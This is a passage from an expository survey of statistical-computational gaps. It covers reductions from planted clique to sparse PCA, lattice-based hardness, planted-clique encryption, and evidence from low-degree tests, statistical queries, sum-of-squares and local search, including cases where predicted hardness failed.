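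These few samples create a sparse direction of extra variance. Let v give equal weight to k coordinates that come from the clique. A sample from a clique member has a squared projection onto v of exactly k, while the average for other samples is 1. Since a sample comes from a clique member with probability K/N, the variance along v is 1 + (k − 1)K/N, so θ is about kK/N, which is about 0.12 in the example. Without the random sign reversals, the averages would not be zero, and a test could find the clique from them alone. The samples must make up only a small share of the vertices so that they are almost independent of one another, as the model requires.

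Since θ is about kK/N, k²/θ² is about (N/K)². For a clique of size N^(1/2−ε), that is N^(1+2ε), while the reduction supplies only a constant fraction of N samples. If a fast test needed fewer than k²/θ² samples by a factor slightly above N^(2ε), it could therefore detect cliques of size N^(1/2−ε), which the planted clique conjecture rules out. When ε is below 1/6, exhaustive search would still succeed on these samples, so the reduction shows a gap if the conjecture is true. Berthet and Rigollet concluded that fast tests need at least k^α/θ² samples for every α below 2, over a wide range of k and with more coordinates than samples. Their semidefinite test succeeds with k² log n / θ² samples, which leaves little room for improvement. *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components*, by Wang, Berthet and Samworth (2014), extended the result from detecting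 the direction to estimating it.

### From coin tosses to Gaussian samples

The samples in this reduction consist of +1s and −1s, so they are not Gaussian. Berthet and Rigollet therefore required a test to work for a broad family of distributions whose variances fluctuate about as much as those of Gaussian data. Their result applies only to fast tests that are robust in this sense, so a fast test that exploits the exact Gaussian form might still succeed.

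Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, explain why converting each sample separately into a Gaussian one does not work. Only a fraction K/N of the samples contain any trace of the clique, whereas every sample in the Gaussian model contains a little of the signal. Separate conversion could therefore produce a θ of at most about K/N, which is too weak for even exhaustive search to detect.

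The conversion has to mix the samples. In *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure*, Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel (2018) replaced the edges with Gaussian numbers and then applied a random rotation, which turns each sample into a random combination of all of them. The rotation leaves the distribution of independent Gaussian noise unchanged and spreads the pattern from the clique evenly over the samples. But the conversion loses some of the signal, so for k well below √m, the resulting bound is about k²/θ samples, which falls short of k²/θ² when θ is small.

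Brennan and Bresler avoided the loss by constructing the covariance matrix before the samples. A clique raises the entries of the adjacency matrix whose row and column both belong to it, just as a sparse direction changes the covariances between pairs of its coordinates. Turning the vertices directly into samples destroys half of this structure. Their reduction converts the graph into a matrix distributed like the covariance matrix of real samples, which requires filling in a diagonal and reproducing the dependence between entries. It then multiplies the square root of this matrix by part of a random rotation to generate samples with that covariance. A companion reduction gave bounds that match the known algorithms up to logarithmic factors when k is well below √m and √n, in a version of the Gaussian model that lets k and θ vary slightly.

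The main reduction also works under a weaker assumption, that cliques smaller than N^a are hard to find for some a > 0, even if a fast algorithm exists for cliques somewhat smaller than √N. If a is at most 1/3, the earlier reductions no longer show any gap, but Brennan and Bresler still obtain the full k²/θ² bound for k below m^(a/3). So even a modest improvement in fast algorithms for very sparse PCA would lead to fast algorithms for cliques smaller than any fixed power of N. The range of k is narrow, however, because even with a = 1/2, m^(a/3) is only 10 for a million samples.

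### The wider web and its limits

Researchers have linked many other statistical problems to planted clique in this way, including finding dense subgraphs and filling in missing entries of matrices. In most of these problems, a small block of raised entries is hidden in a larger matrix of noise. Converting planted clique into problems without this structure proved much harder.

Brennan and Bresler (2020), in *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage*, found that it helps to start reductions from a version of planted clique that reveals a little about where the clique is. In one version, the vertices come in k equal groups, each containing exactly one clique member. For a clique of 500 among a million vertices, the solver would know that each of 500 groups of 2,000 contains one member. This lowers the number of possible cliques from about 10^1,866 to about 10^1,650.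 Known fast algorithms gain little from this information, but a reduction can use the extra regularity. They used such versions to derive gaps for communities in networks, mixtures of sparse regressions, and tensor PCA, in which the data form an array with three or more dimensions.

Another of their examples is estimating an average that is zero in all but k coordinates when someone has corrupted a small share of the samples. Unlimited search needs samples roughly in proportion to k, while fast methods need about k². Iakovidis and Pensia's algorithm works with about k² samples for a broad family of distributions, so known algorithms match the predicted limit here too.

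These results require stronger assumptions than the planted clique conjecture, since revealing information can only make a problem easier. Brennan and Bresler supported their assumptions by showing that certain broad families of algorithms fail on the versions that reveal information. They also suggested that planted clique may be the wrong starting point for a general theory.

Another limitation is that most reductions go in only one direction, whereas the hardest problems in NP all reduce to one another. A fast algorithm for planted clique would remove the main support for the sparse PCA gap without providing a fast algorithm for sparse PCA. Bresler and Harbuzova (2025), in *Computational Equivalence of Spiked Covariance and Spiked Wigner Models via Gram-Schmidt Perturbation*, describe the known reductions as a partial order of hardness. They established the first two-way link between well-studied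 problems of this kind by connecting sparse PCA with the spiked Wigner model, in which one observes a single n × n matrix containing a sparse pattern of strength λ and independent noise. The two problems correspond when λ = θ√m. The noise in a covariance matrix is dependent across entries because all the entries come from the same samples, and their reduction removes this dependence while keeping the signal. It covers much of the range in which there are at least as many samples as coordinates, so it does not apply to the gene example, which has far fewer patients than genes.

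Despite these limits, reductions have an advantage over studying algorithms one family at a time. Researchers who have shown only that existing kinds of algorithm fail must do new work when another kind appears, but a reduction from planted clique covers every fast algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet. Maleki and colleagues make the same point by noting that a breakthrough on the statistical problem would also be a breakthrough on the problem reduced to it.

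### Hardness from lattices

Some statistical problems are hard if certain lattice problems used in cryptography are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, made up of all whole-number combinations of a set of basis vectors. When the basis vectors given are long and nearly parallel, finding the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice, even approximately, appears to be very hard, including for a quantum computer. Much of the newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on this assumption, which cryptographers continue to test.

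For some lattice problems, unlike planted clique, average-case hardness is known to follow from worst-case hardness. In 2005 Oded Regev introduced learning with errors, the problem of finding hidden whole numbers from random linear equations whose answers contain small errors, with all arithmetic done modulo a fixed number. He proved that a fast algorithm for random instances would give a fast quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in every lattice. This does not show that learning with errors is hard if P ≠ NP, because approximating short vectors to the accuracy in his proof is not known to be NP-hard.

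In 2021 Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang carried this over to Gaussian data. They studied a cloud of points that lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along one hidden direction, like a stack of pancakes. Along any direction that is not very close to the hidden one, the layers blur together and the cloud looks like ordinary Gaussian noise. They proved that a fast algorithm able to tell such a cloud from Gaussian noise would give a fast quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems.

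Each layer is approximately a Gaussian cloud flattened in one direction, so the stack is a mixture of Gaussians. Such mixtures describe data that come from several groups, and learning one means estimating its overall density. A fast algorithm for learning them could also be used to detect the layers. So if the lattice problems are hard, no fast algorithm can learn general mixtures of about √n or more Gaussians in n dimensions. A polynomial number of samples contains enough information, since a search over all directions would reveal the layers.

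A year later, Aparna Gupte, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan gave a direct reduction from learning with errors that does not need a quantum computer. They lowered the number of Gaussians needed for hardness from √n to n^ε, for any fixed ε > 0. Under the stronger assumption that learning with errors takes exponential time, they showed that even a mixture of about log n Gaussians takes more than polynomial time to learn. In 2024 they used lattice problems to show that sparse linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a few relevant variables among many, is hard when the variables are strongly correlated in an unfavourable way.

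A feasible amount of extra data closes the gap in sparse PCA but not in the mixture problem. In sparse PCA, a fast method succeeds once the number of samples rises from about k log(n/k) to about k². With the layered Gaussians, no polynomial number of samples is enough for a fast learner, just as no feasible number of examples lets it learn a pseudorandom function. The mixture results apply to the worst mixtures of a given size. Fast algorithms can learn mixtures whose groups are well separated, but they fail on the layered Gaussians because the layers overlap almost completely in every direction but one.

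### Encryption from planted clique

Hardness can also be transferred in the opposite direction, from a statistical problem to cryptography. Many kinds of average-case hardness are enough for encryption between people who already share a secret. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. This requires a problem that is hard for everyone except the person who set it up, and nearly all known schemes use problems from number theory, algebra, error-correcting codes or lattices. A planted clique seems a natural candidate for a private key, since whoever plants it knows where it is. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson built public-key schemes from related problems in 2010, but left open how to use the standard planted clique problem.

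*Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, by Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, constructs a scheme that uses the planted clique conjecture together with a second assumption. The scheme needs a somewhat stronger version of the usual conjecture. This version states that, for some clique size N^δ with δ below 1/2, no algorithm that runs in time N^((log N)^α) can reliably detect the clique, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. Exhaustive search takes time of about N^(log N), so the assumption does not conflict with any known algorithm. The constants can be tiny, for example α = δ = 0.001.

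The other assumption concerns noisy linear equations modulo a large prime. Each equation involves on the order of log n of the n unknowns, and a small random share of the answers is wrong. The assumption is that no fast algorithm can tell these answers from random numbers if the equations are expanding, meaning that any small group of them involves many different unknowns. Without that condition, a few equations might involve so few unknowns between them that an algorithm could combine the equations to cancel the unknowns and check whether the answers are consistent.

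The construction turns a graph into a system of such equations, and an encrypted message consists of noisy answers to them. A clique planted in the graph creates a hidden weakness in the system, which the owner of the key uses to decrypt the message. An eavesdropper who cannot detect the clique cannot distinguish the published system from one made from a purely random graph. The equations made from a random graph are expanding, and the noisy answers to them look random. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, if both assumptions hold, no polynomial-time eavesdropper can learn anything useful about the message.

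Neither assumption was previously known to give public-key encryption by itself. Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson had built a scheme from noisy equations alone, but it works only when far fewer of the equations have wrong answers. At that lower noise level, an attacker who knew one small set of overlapping equations could break the scheme. At the new construction's higher noise level, no attack is known even for someone with unlimited time to study the equations in advance. It remains open whether planted clique alone is enough.

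## How hardness is argued without a proof

Every chain of reductions has to start with a problem believed to be hard for some other reason. For planted clique, the reasons are three decades of failed attempts to find a better algorithm and a set of theorems, each proving that one broad class of algorithms fails when the clique's size is well below √n. Researchers look for a class that is simple enough to analyse but includes most of the fast methods in use. If the whole class fails at the same clique sizes as the best known algorithms, they infer that no fast algorithm can find much smaller cliques than those algorithms do.

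How strong this inference is depends on how many fast algorithms the class includes and how often similar inferences have been right. Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* that most of the evidence for gaps still comes from such inferences, because reductions are so difficult to design. One task, for example, is to prove that a random logical formula has no solution. Nobody has managed to reduce the version with four variables per clause to the version with three. A result about a narrow class can also be useful in itself. Maleki and colleagues note that if methods based on eigenvectors provably fail on a problem, practitioners can stop tuning them and try something else.

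### Low-degree tests

A low-degree test computes a polynomial in the data and outputs "planted" if the value is high. The degree is the largest number of data values multiplied together in any term. If each pair of vertices is labeled +1 or −1, as in Kunisky and Mao's work, counting edges takes a polynomial of degree 1 and counting triangles takes one of degree 3. Their sums over patterns are also polynomials of this kind.

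For any polynomial f, consider the ratio

(average of f on planted data − average of f on pure noise) / (standard deviation of f on pure noise).

The low-degree advantage is the largest value of this ratio over all polynomials of degree at most D. If it shrinks to zero as n grows, planting the structure shifts every such polynomial by much less than its ordinary fluctuations. If it grows without limit, some polynomial shifts by many standard deviations and will usually make a good test. In the planted clique conjecture, "advantage" instead means a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

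For planted clique, as before, the value of a pattern is the product of the labels of the pairs it covers. On a purely random graph, this value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the values of different patterns are uncorrelated. Any polynomial in the labels is a weighted sum of these values, because the square of a label is always 1. In a planted graph, a pattern entirely inside the clique always has value 1. Any other pattern includes at least one random label, so its value still averages 0. The average value of a pattern on v vertices in a planted graph is therefore about (k/n)^v, the probability that v given vertices all belong to the clique.

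Suppose a polynomial gives pattern p the weight w_p, and let a_p be the planted average of that pattern. The ratio is then Σ w_p·a_p / √(Σ w_p²), which is largest when the weights are proportional to the planted averages. With those weights, the square of the advantage is

Σ a_p² ≈ Σ (k/n)^(2v),

where the sum runs over all patterns with at most D pairs. About n^v patterns have v vertices, so together they contribute about

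n^v · (k/n)^(2v) = (k²/n)^v.

This shrinks as v increases if k is below √n, and grows if k is above it. *A Tutorial on the Method of Orthogonal Polynomials for Random Graphs* (Cheng Mao, 2025) introduces the method with planted clique because the same patterns provide both the algorithms above √n and the evidence of hardness below it.

For a clique of 100 among a million vertices, k²/n is 0.01. The roughly n²/2 single edges contribute 0.00005 to the squared advantage. The advantage from edges alone is therefore 0.007, which equals the clique's 2,500 extra edges divided by the standard deviation of the edge count, 354,000. All patterns on three vertices together add less than a millionth to the squared advantage. For a clique of 1,000, k²/n is 1, and patterns on two, three, four and five vertices contribute about 0.5, 0.7, 1.7 and 6.4, so the advantage increases quickly with the degree.

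These figures include a factor that the formula leaves out, because the same v vertices can carry many different patterns. *Is Planted Coloring Easier than Planted Clique?* (2023) bounds the number of patterns by both 2^(v²) and v^(2D). If k = n^(1/2−α), then (k²/n)^v is n^(−2αv). When v is at most α log₂ n, the factor 2^(v²) is at most n^(αv), so the patterns on v vertices contribute at most n^(−αv). For larger v, the bound v^(2D) keeps the contributions this small for every D up to a constant times (log n)²/log log n, so the advantage vanishes for all these degrees.

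Polynomials of much higher degree would succeed, because they can count cliques of roughly 2 log₂ n vertices. In a graph of a million vertices, this means counting cliques of 34 vertices. Each contains 561 pairs, so the count is a polynomial of degree 561, far above log₂ n, which is about 20.

### Why a degree of about log n represents polynomial time

A polynomial of fixed degree has a polynomial number of terms, so a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time. But fixed degrees are too low to include eigenvector methods. The usual way to find a matrix's leading eigenvector is power iteration, which starts with a random list of n numbers and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix. Suppose n = 1,000,000 and the largest eigenvalue is twice the next largest. The starting list's component along the leading eigenvector is only about a thousandth of the list's total length. Each multiplication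 doubles this component relative to the others, so it is about as large as the rest combined after 10 multiplications and about a thousand times larger after 20.

Each multiplication raises the degree by one, so every number in the final list is a polynomial of degree 20 in the matrix entries. That polynomial would have about 10^120 terms if written out, but the computer only has to multiply a matrix by a list 20 times. In general, a constant times log n multiplications are enough if the largest eigenvalue exceeds the others by a fixed percentage. Researchers therefore use polynomials of degree slightly above log n to represent all polynomial-time algorithms.

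Low-degree polynomials do not correspond exactly to fast algorithms. Some polynomials of degree log n take quasi-polynomial time to evaluate by the fastest known method, so a proof that all polynomials of that degree fail also covers methods not known to be fast. There are also fast algorithms that are not low-degree polynomials, such as Gaussian elimination. It solves exact linear equations by cancelling one unknown after another, and it can find a hidden pattern that involves hundreds of data values at once.

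Noise destroys the information in large patterns, which low-degree tests cannot use, and leaves most of the information they can use. If each label has probability ε of being replaced by a fresh coin toss, the planted average of a pattern with d pairs is multiplied by (1 − ε)^d. With ε = 1%, a pattern of 20 pairs keeps 82% of its average, while a pattern of 1,000 pairs keeps 0.004%. Noise also stops Gaussian elimination from working, because a few wrong equations spoil the result.

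Samuel Hopkins turned this reasoning into a general conjecture in his 2018 thesis. Roughly, if the names of the vertices carry no information and the advantage vanishes for degrees slightly above log n, then no polynomial-time test can reliably detect the structure once the data contain some independent noise. Songtao Mao showed that the conjecture is false in this generality by constructing graphs that violate it in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026), but researchers still use the calculation as evidence for particular problems. Hopkins also proposed a version for slower algorithms, in which polynomials of degree D represent a running time of about n^D. Ding and colleagues used a calculation of this kind as evidence for their trade-off between time and samples in sparse PCA.

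### The record of low-degree predictions

The main argument for the method is that its predictions have matched the best known algorithms in many unrelated problems. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (Chen and Li, 2026) lists as examples planted clique and planted dense subgraphs, sparse PCA, tensor decomposition, community detection, matching correlated networks, group testing, sparse linear regression and optimisation on random graphs. For random logical formulas, the prediction is correct up to a constant factor.

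Community detection is an especially demanding case because the predicted threshold is exact. Suppose a network has q equally large communities, and two members are linked with probability a/n if they belong to the same community and b/n if they don't. Physicists predicted that fast algorithms work when

(a − b)² > q·(a + (q − 1)·b),

a boundary known as the Kesten–Stigum threshold. With two communities and b = 1, it lies between a = 4, where the two sides are 9 and 10, and a = 5, where they are 16 and 12. Hopkins and David Steurer derived this threshold from low-degree polynomials in 2017. It was the first sharp threshold that anyone had obtained in this way, as Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira recount in *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019), the lecture notes that made the method widely known. With two communities, nothing works below the threshold. With many communities,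 exhaustive search does, so there is a gap.

The same approach can predict when recovery is hard. The test is then how closely the best low-degree polynomial can approximate a hidden quantity, such as whether two data points belong to the same group, rather than a comparison of averages. The polynomials fail if they do no better than a constant guess, which ignores the data. *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (2026) applies this test to clustering. It appeared after the counterexamples to the general conjecture, but it still describes the failure of low-degree polynomials as one of the strongest available arguments for a computational barrier.

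### What a vanishing advantage proves

A vanishing advantage means only that each low-degree polynomial has nearly the same average on planted data as on noise. The values could still be spread out differently, and a test could use that difference, so a vanishing advantage does not rule out every test based on low-degree polynomials. Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira did rule out one important kind of test, by showing that the advantage at degree D cannot vanish if a polynomial of degree D/2 has a high average on planted data and almost never reaches that level on noise.

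Hsieh and colleagues went further for data with enough symmetry. They considered data sets that are lists of n bits, where reordering a list never changes its probability. If the advantage vanishes at a degree of order log n, then after a little noise is added, no test at all can tell planted lists from coin tosses. This is possible because only the number of ones can matter. For matrices, where the arrangement matters too, they could rule out only tests that sum a single connected pattern of fixed size over the whole matrix. Ruling out eigenvector methods would require the same result for patterns of about log n vertices.

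One example is the spiked Wigner version of sparse PCA, in which a signal of strength λ is hidden in a single noisy matrix. With n = 100,000 and 100 non-zero coordinates, unlimited search can detect the signal when λ is above about 10, while known fast algorithms need λ to be about 100, ignoring logarithmic factors. The problem is therefore in the hard regime at λ = 32, and the advantage vanishes as n grows and the other quantities scale with it. The theorem then shows that no sum over a fixed small pattern can detect the signal once there is noise.

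Chen and Li studied graphs in which each vertex has c edges on average, with a copy of some known graph planted in them. When c is at most 1, or when the planted graph is close enough to a tree, a vanishing low-degree advantage means that no test can detect the planted graph once noise is added, however long it runs. Detection in these cases fails because of a lack of information rather than computational hardness. When c is above 1, the conclusion requires some restriction on the planted graph, because Chen and Li constructed examples in which the advantage vanishes up to degree (log n)² but unlimited search can still detect the planted graph despite the noise.

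### Statistical queries

In 1993 Michael Kearns introduced a model of learning in which algorithms use data only through averages. A statistical query algorithm never sees an individual example. It chooses a function of one example and receives the average of that function, with an error that can be as large as the random fluctuation expected from m samples. An adversary may choose the errors within this limit. Kearns wanted to find algorithms that still work when some labels are wrong, and methods that rely on averages often do. Many common methods fit the model at least approximately, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks.

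Planted clique provides one graph instead of independent samples, so there is nothing to average over. Vitaly Feldman and four colleagues studied a bipartite version that does have samples. Each of n samples is a list of n bits. Most samples are coin tosses throughout, but with probability k/n a sample has ones in all of k hidden positions and coin tosses elsewhere. The samples and positions form the two sides of a graph, with an edge for each one, so the planted samples and the hidden positions form a clique-like block. They proved that when k is n^(1/2−δ), for any fixed δ > 0, a statistical query algorithm needs more than a polynomial number of queries if the answers are only as accurate as n samples would allow.

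With a million samples and 100 hidden positions, the average bit in a hidden position is 0.50005, but the answer to a query can be off by 0.0005, so an adversary can answer 0.5. A more specific query can do better. The share of samples with ones in ten chosen positions is 0.00098 for pure coin tosses and 0.00108 if all ten positions are hidden ones, a difference about three times the expected fluctuation. But ten random positions are all hidden ones only about once in 10^40 tries. Guessing seeds in planted clique fails for the same reason.

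The adversary in the statistical query model makes lower bounds easier to prove, but it can also make problems look harder than they are. Maleki and colleagues give the example of tensor PCA, where each sample is a four-dimensional array with p entries along each side and a faint hidden pattern formed by multiplying four vectors together. A fast eigenvector-type method recovers the pattern from about p² samples. Statistical query algorithms with a polynomial number of queries need about p³ samples if the four vectors are the same, and p⁴ if they can differ. With p = 100, the fast method needs about 10,000 samples, while the statistical query algorithms need about a million or a hundred million.

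Random errors tend to cancel, while an adversary's errors need not. Averaging m samples leaves an error of about 1/√m in each of the p⁴ entries, which can be arranged as a p² × p² matrix. Random errors together produce a false signal of strength about p/√m in this matrix, but an adversary who makes them all line up can raise it to p²/√m. A pattern of strength 1 therefore requires at least p² samples when the errors are random and p⁴ when they are adversarial. Real data do not contain an adversary, so the higher figure is weak evidence about what fast algorithms can do.

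Message passing also gives the wrong sample requirement for tensor PCA. Without initial information about the hidden vector, it needs about p³ samples, although many researchers had regarded it as the best fast method for problems of this type. In 2019, Alexander Wein, Ahmed El Alaoui and Cristopher Moore corrected this by passing messages between groups of coordinates, which lowered the requirement to p², up to logarithmic factors. In planted clique, message passing gives the correct order, √n, but Kunisky and Mao's more complex patterns show that its constant is too high. Low-degree polynomials predict the correct order in both problems. Wein's 2025 survey draws on such comparisons and uses low-degree polynomials as its main tool.

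For detection, however, statistical queries and low-degree tests usually agree. Matthew Brennan, Guy Bresler and three colleagues proved in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* (2020) that, under mild conditions, a lower bound for one class implies a similar bound for the other. In bipartite planted clique, for example, a pattern involving L positions and R samples has a planted average of (k/n)^(L+R), so the calculation is almost the same as for an ordinary graph. The theorem concerns detection, so it does not conflict with the tensor example, where the task is to estimate the pattern. When both methods predict that detection is hard, they therefore count as roughly one piece of evidence.

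### The sum-of-squares hierarchy

The sum-of-squares hierarchy is a family of increasingly powerful algorithms for proving that something does not exist. To apply it to cliques, give each vertex i a number x_i, which is 1 if the vertex belongs to the clique and 0 otherwise. The product x_i·x_j must be 0 for every pair without an edge. The degree-d algorithm looks for a table that assigns a value to every product of up to d of these numbers, as if the values were averages over a randomly chosen clique. The values must satisfy the equations, and the average they give for the square of any polynomial of degree up to d/2 must be non-negative.

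Every clique produces a valid table, but some valid tables do not come from any clique. If the calculation shows that no valid table makes the sum of the x_i larger than V, it proves that the graph has no clique with more than V vertices. Finding the largest possible sum takes about n^d time, up to a constant factor in the exponent. A higher degree d imposes more conditions and gives a better bound, but takes longer.

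Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016), in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem*, proved that this does not work much below √n. In a purely random graph, the bound that degree d provides is almost always at least

n^(1/2 − c·√(d/log n))

for some constant c. For any fixed d, and even for d that grows more slowly than log n, the exponent approaches 1/2 as n increases. The largest clique in such a graph has only about 2 log₂ n vertices, so the method greatly overestimates it.

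To prove this, Barak and colleagues had to construct a table that looks as if it came from a clique of nearly √n vertices, in a graph that contains no such clique. Their method, pseudo-calibration, requires any simple function of the graph and the supposed clique to have the same average as it would with a real planted clique. These averages involve the same patterns as a low-degree test, and the construction works because planting a clique smaller than √n barely changes the small patterns. The low-degree method came from this work, when researchers later realised that they could do the short calculation with patterns and skip the much longer proof about tables.

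Hopkins and five colleagues made the connection more explicit in *The power of sum-of-squares for detecting hidden structures* (2017). For a large family of planted problems, they showed that whenever the sum-of-squares hierarchy succeeds, so does a simpler method that uses an eigenvalue of a matrix whose entries are low-degree polynomials. They also proved nearly tight limits for tensor PCA and sparse PCA. These limits were the first to suggest that handling signals too weak for existing polynomial-time algorithms would take time exponential in a power of n.

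A lower bound for the hierarchy is strictly about refutation, which means proving that a random graph contains no large clique. This is the task Saks asked about. A fast detection method need not supply such proofs, so the hierarchy's failure to refute does not show that detection is hard. Wein's survey separates the two tasks for this reason.

Refutation can be harder than finding the best solution. One example starts with a symmetric n × n table of random numbers. Each index gets a sign, +1 or −1, and every entry is multiplied by the signs of its row and column. The goal is to choose the signs that make the total as large as possible. The largest eigenvalue gives an upper bound that is quick to compute, and the true maximum is about 76% of that bound. In 2019 Andrea Montanari found a fast algorithm that gets as close to the true maximum as one likes, assuming a property that physicists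 expect this problem to have. A year later, Mrinalkanti Ghosh and four colleagues proved that sum of squares cannot certify anything noticeably better than the eigenvalue bound, even when its degree grows as a small power of n.

### Local search and the overlap gap

The oldest evidence that planted clique is hard is a 1992 result by Jerrum about a local search algorithm, the Metropolis process. At each step, the process picks a random vertex. If the vertex has edges to every member of the current clique, it joins, and if it is already a member, it leaves with some fixed probability. Larger cliques are therefore more likely in the long run. Jerrum proved that when the planted clique has n^β vertices, with β below 1/2, there is a starting clique from which the process takes more than polynomial time to reach even a clique slightly larger than log₂ n.

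In a graph of a million vertices with a planted clique of 100, for example, a clique built by chance from outsiders (vertices not in the planted clique) stops growing at around 20 members, because only about one outsider in 2^20 has edges to all of them. Planted members can't join either. The process has to shrink the clique to about seven outsiders before even one planted member fits. But nearly 8,000 other outsiders also fit at that size, so the clique almost always fills up with outsiders again.

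Jerrum's theorem left open whether the process might succeed from a more natural starting point. In 2023 Zongchen Chen, Elchanan Mossel and Ilias Zadik proved that, over a wide range of settings, it also fails when it starts with no vertices. But it fails even for cliques much larger than √n, which other fast methods find easily, so the failure of local search is weak evidence about fast algorithms in general.

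The overlap gap property generalises this idea of a barrier. A problem has the property if any two good enough solutions are either very similar or very different. An algorithm that changes its solution in small steps must then pass through worse solutions to get from one group of good ones to another. Maleki and colleagues point out that the barrier depends on how one measures the quality of a solution, and that a different cost function may have no such barrier.

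The property has been most useful in problems with no planted structure. One example is finding the largest independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them, in a sparse random graph with a large average degree. Simple methods find a set about half as large as the maximum, and no known fast method does noticeably better. Nothing is hidden in the graph, so the comparison between planted data and noise does not apply.

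In 2014 David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan proved that independent sets larger than about 85% of the maximum have an overlap gap, and used this to rule out local algorithms. A local algorithm decides whether to include a vertex using only the surrounding part of the graph and random numbers attached to the vertices there. Two runs with the same random numbers produce identical sets. If the second run's random numbers are then replaced one at a time, each change affects only a few vertices, so the overlap between the two sets falls gradually to a small value. Along the way it must take a value inside the gap, which is impossible if both sets are larger than about 85% of the maximum.

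Mustazee Rahman and Bálint Virág later lowered the limit from 85% to 50% by considering many sets at once, so it now matches what simple methods achieve. Wein extended the result to low-degree polynomials in 2020. The argument works for any stable algorithm, meaning one whose output changes only slightly when its input does, but not for unstable algorithms such as Gaussian elimination.

### Quantum algorithms

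All these theorems concern classical algorithms, and nobody knows how far they extend to quantum computers. Quantum algorithms speed up some related problems. In 2020, Matthew Hastings found one for tensor PCA that runs in about the fourth root of the time the corresponding classical method takes. But it works at signal strengths where that classical method already succeeds, so it does not close the gap. In *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements*, Havlicek, Docter and Khot (2026) examined whether natural quantum methods could detect planted cliques of size n^(1/2−ε).

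One quantum method stores the label of every pair of vertices as a sign in a quantum state. For a million vertices, the state needs only 39 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, but measuring one copy reveals little about the graph. Reliable detection provably takes at least on the order of n^(1+2ε)·(ln n)² copies, even with unlimited time to measure them together. For a clique of 100 among a million vertices, the bound implies a success rate of at most 56% with 130 million copies, compared with 50% for guessing. The proof uses the same sum of squared planted averages as the low-degree advantage, but it includes patterns of every size and gives less weight to those with more pairs. With infinitely many copies, the best test is to count the cliques of size k in the graph and in its complement, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

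Researchers have also tried to exploit symmetry. Shuffling a random graph's edges among all pairs of vertices leaves it equally random but breaks up a planted clique. A quantum computer can quickly perform the Schur transform, which separates a state into parts according to how it behaves under such shuffling. Measuring only the label that identifies the part reveals nothing beyond the number of edges, which is useless for detecting cliques smaller than √n. The rest of the state still contains enough information to detect the clique almost perfectly, but no one knows an efficient way to measure it.

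Detecting a planted clique would be easy if the algorithm received a quantum superposition of all possible graphs instead of one graph, with each graph weighted by its probability with or without a planted clique. Havlicek and colleagues showed that a single such state lets an algorithm detect any clique noticeably larger than 2 log₂ n in time proportional to n². The algorithm tests whether the state is the uniform superposition that represents pure noise, without searching for a clique. An ordinary graph does not supply this superposition, so the method does not work when one graph is the only input. Whether a quantum computer can detect a planted clique smaller than √n from an ordinary graph remains open.

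## Where predictions of hardness have failed

Fast algorithms have several times succeeded where the methods of the previous section predicted failure. The best-known example is a system of parity equations. There are n unknown bits, and each equation gives the sum of three randomly chosen bits as odd or even. The task is to tell whether these parities all come from one hidden assignment of the bits (the planted version) or from coin tosses (the noise version).

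A low-degree test can combine only a few equations at a time. A combination is informative if every unknown appears in it an even number of times, because the unknowns then cancel and the planted answers must have an even sum. The simplest is a pair of equations with the same three unknowns. With n = 10,000 there are about 1.7 × 10¹¹ trios of unknowns, so it takes about a million equations, or n^(3/2), before a few pairs share a trio. Slightly larger combinations hardly change this, and low-degree tests fail when there are far fewer than n^(3/2) equations, as Wein explains.

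Gaussian elimination needs only slightly more than n equations. Any 10,100 equations in 10,000 unknowns have at least 100 independent combinations in which all the unknowns cancel. Planted answers always have an even sum in these combinations, whereas with coin tosses the probability that all the sums are even is at most 2^(−100). The combinations usually involve thousands of equations, far too many for a polynomial of degree log n to combine. Statistical queries, sum of squares and methods from statistical physics all give the same wrong threshold here, so agreement among them does not prove that a problem is hard.

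Elimination breaks down once a constant share of the equations is wrong, because it adds many equations together and the errors accumulate. If 1% of the answers are wrong, two planted equations with the same unknowns still agree 98% of the time. But if a sum of 1,000 planted answers should be even, the probability that it is even exceeds one half by less than one part in a billion. Researchers believe that the noisy problem is hard below about n^(3/2) equations. Wein suggests that this threshold for noise-tolerant algorithms is arguably more meaningful than the true one.

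### Exact data and lattice reduction

Lattice basis reduction has beaten predicted barriers in a similar way. The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, replaces a lattice's long, nearly parallel basis vectors with shorter ones in polynomial time. One statistical problem is to find a vector v, whose n entries are all +1 or −1, in an otherwise random subspace of dimension d. Low-degree algorithms find v only if d is well below √n. In 2022, Ilias Zadik, Min Jae Song, Alexander Wein and Joan Bruna, and separately Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane, showed that LLL finds v for every d up to n − 1.

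When d = n − 1, the subspace amounts to a single equation,

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ = 0,

with known random coefficients. If the coefficients have enough digits, v and its multiples are the only solutions in reasonably small whole numbers, and finding v becomes a matter of finding a short vector in a lattice. LLL guarantees only a vector within an exponential factor of the shortest, but extra digits make every competing vector longer than that.

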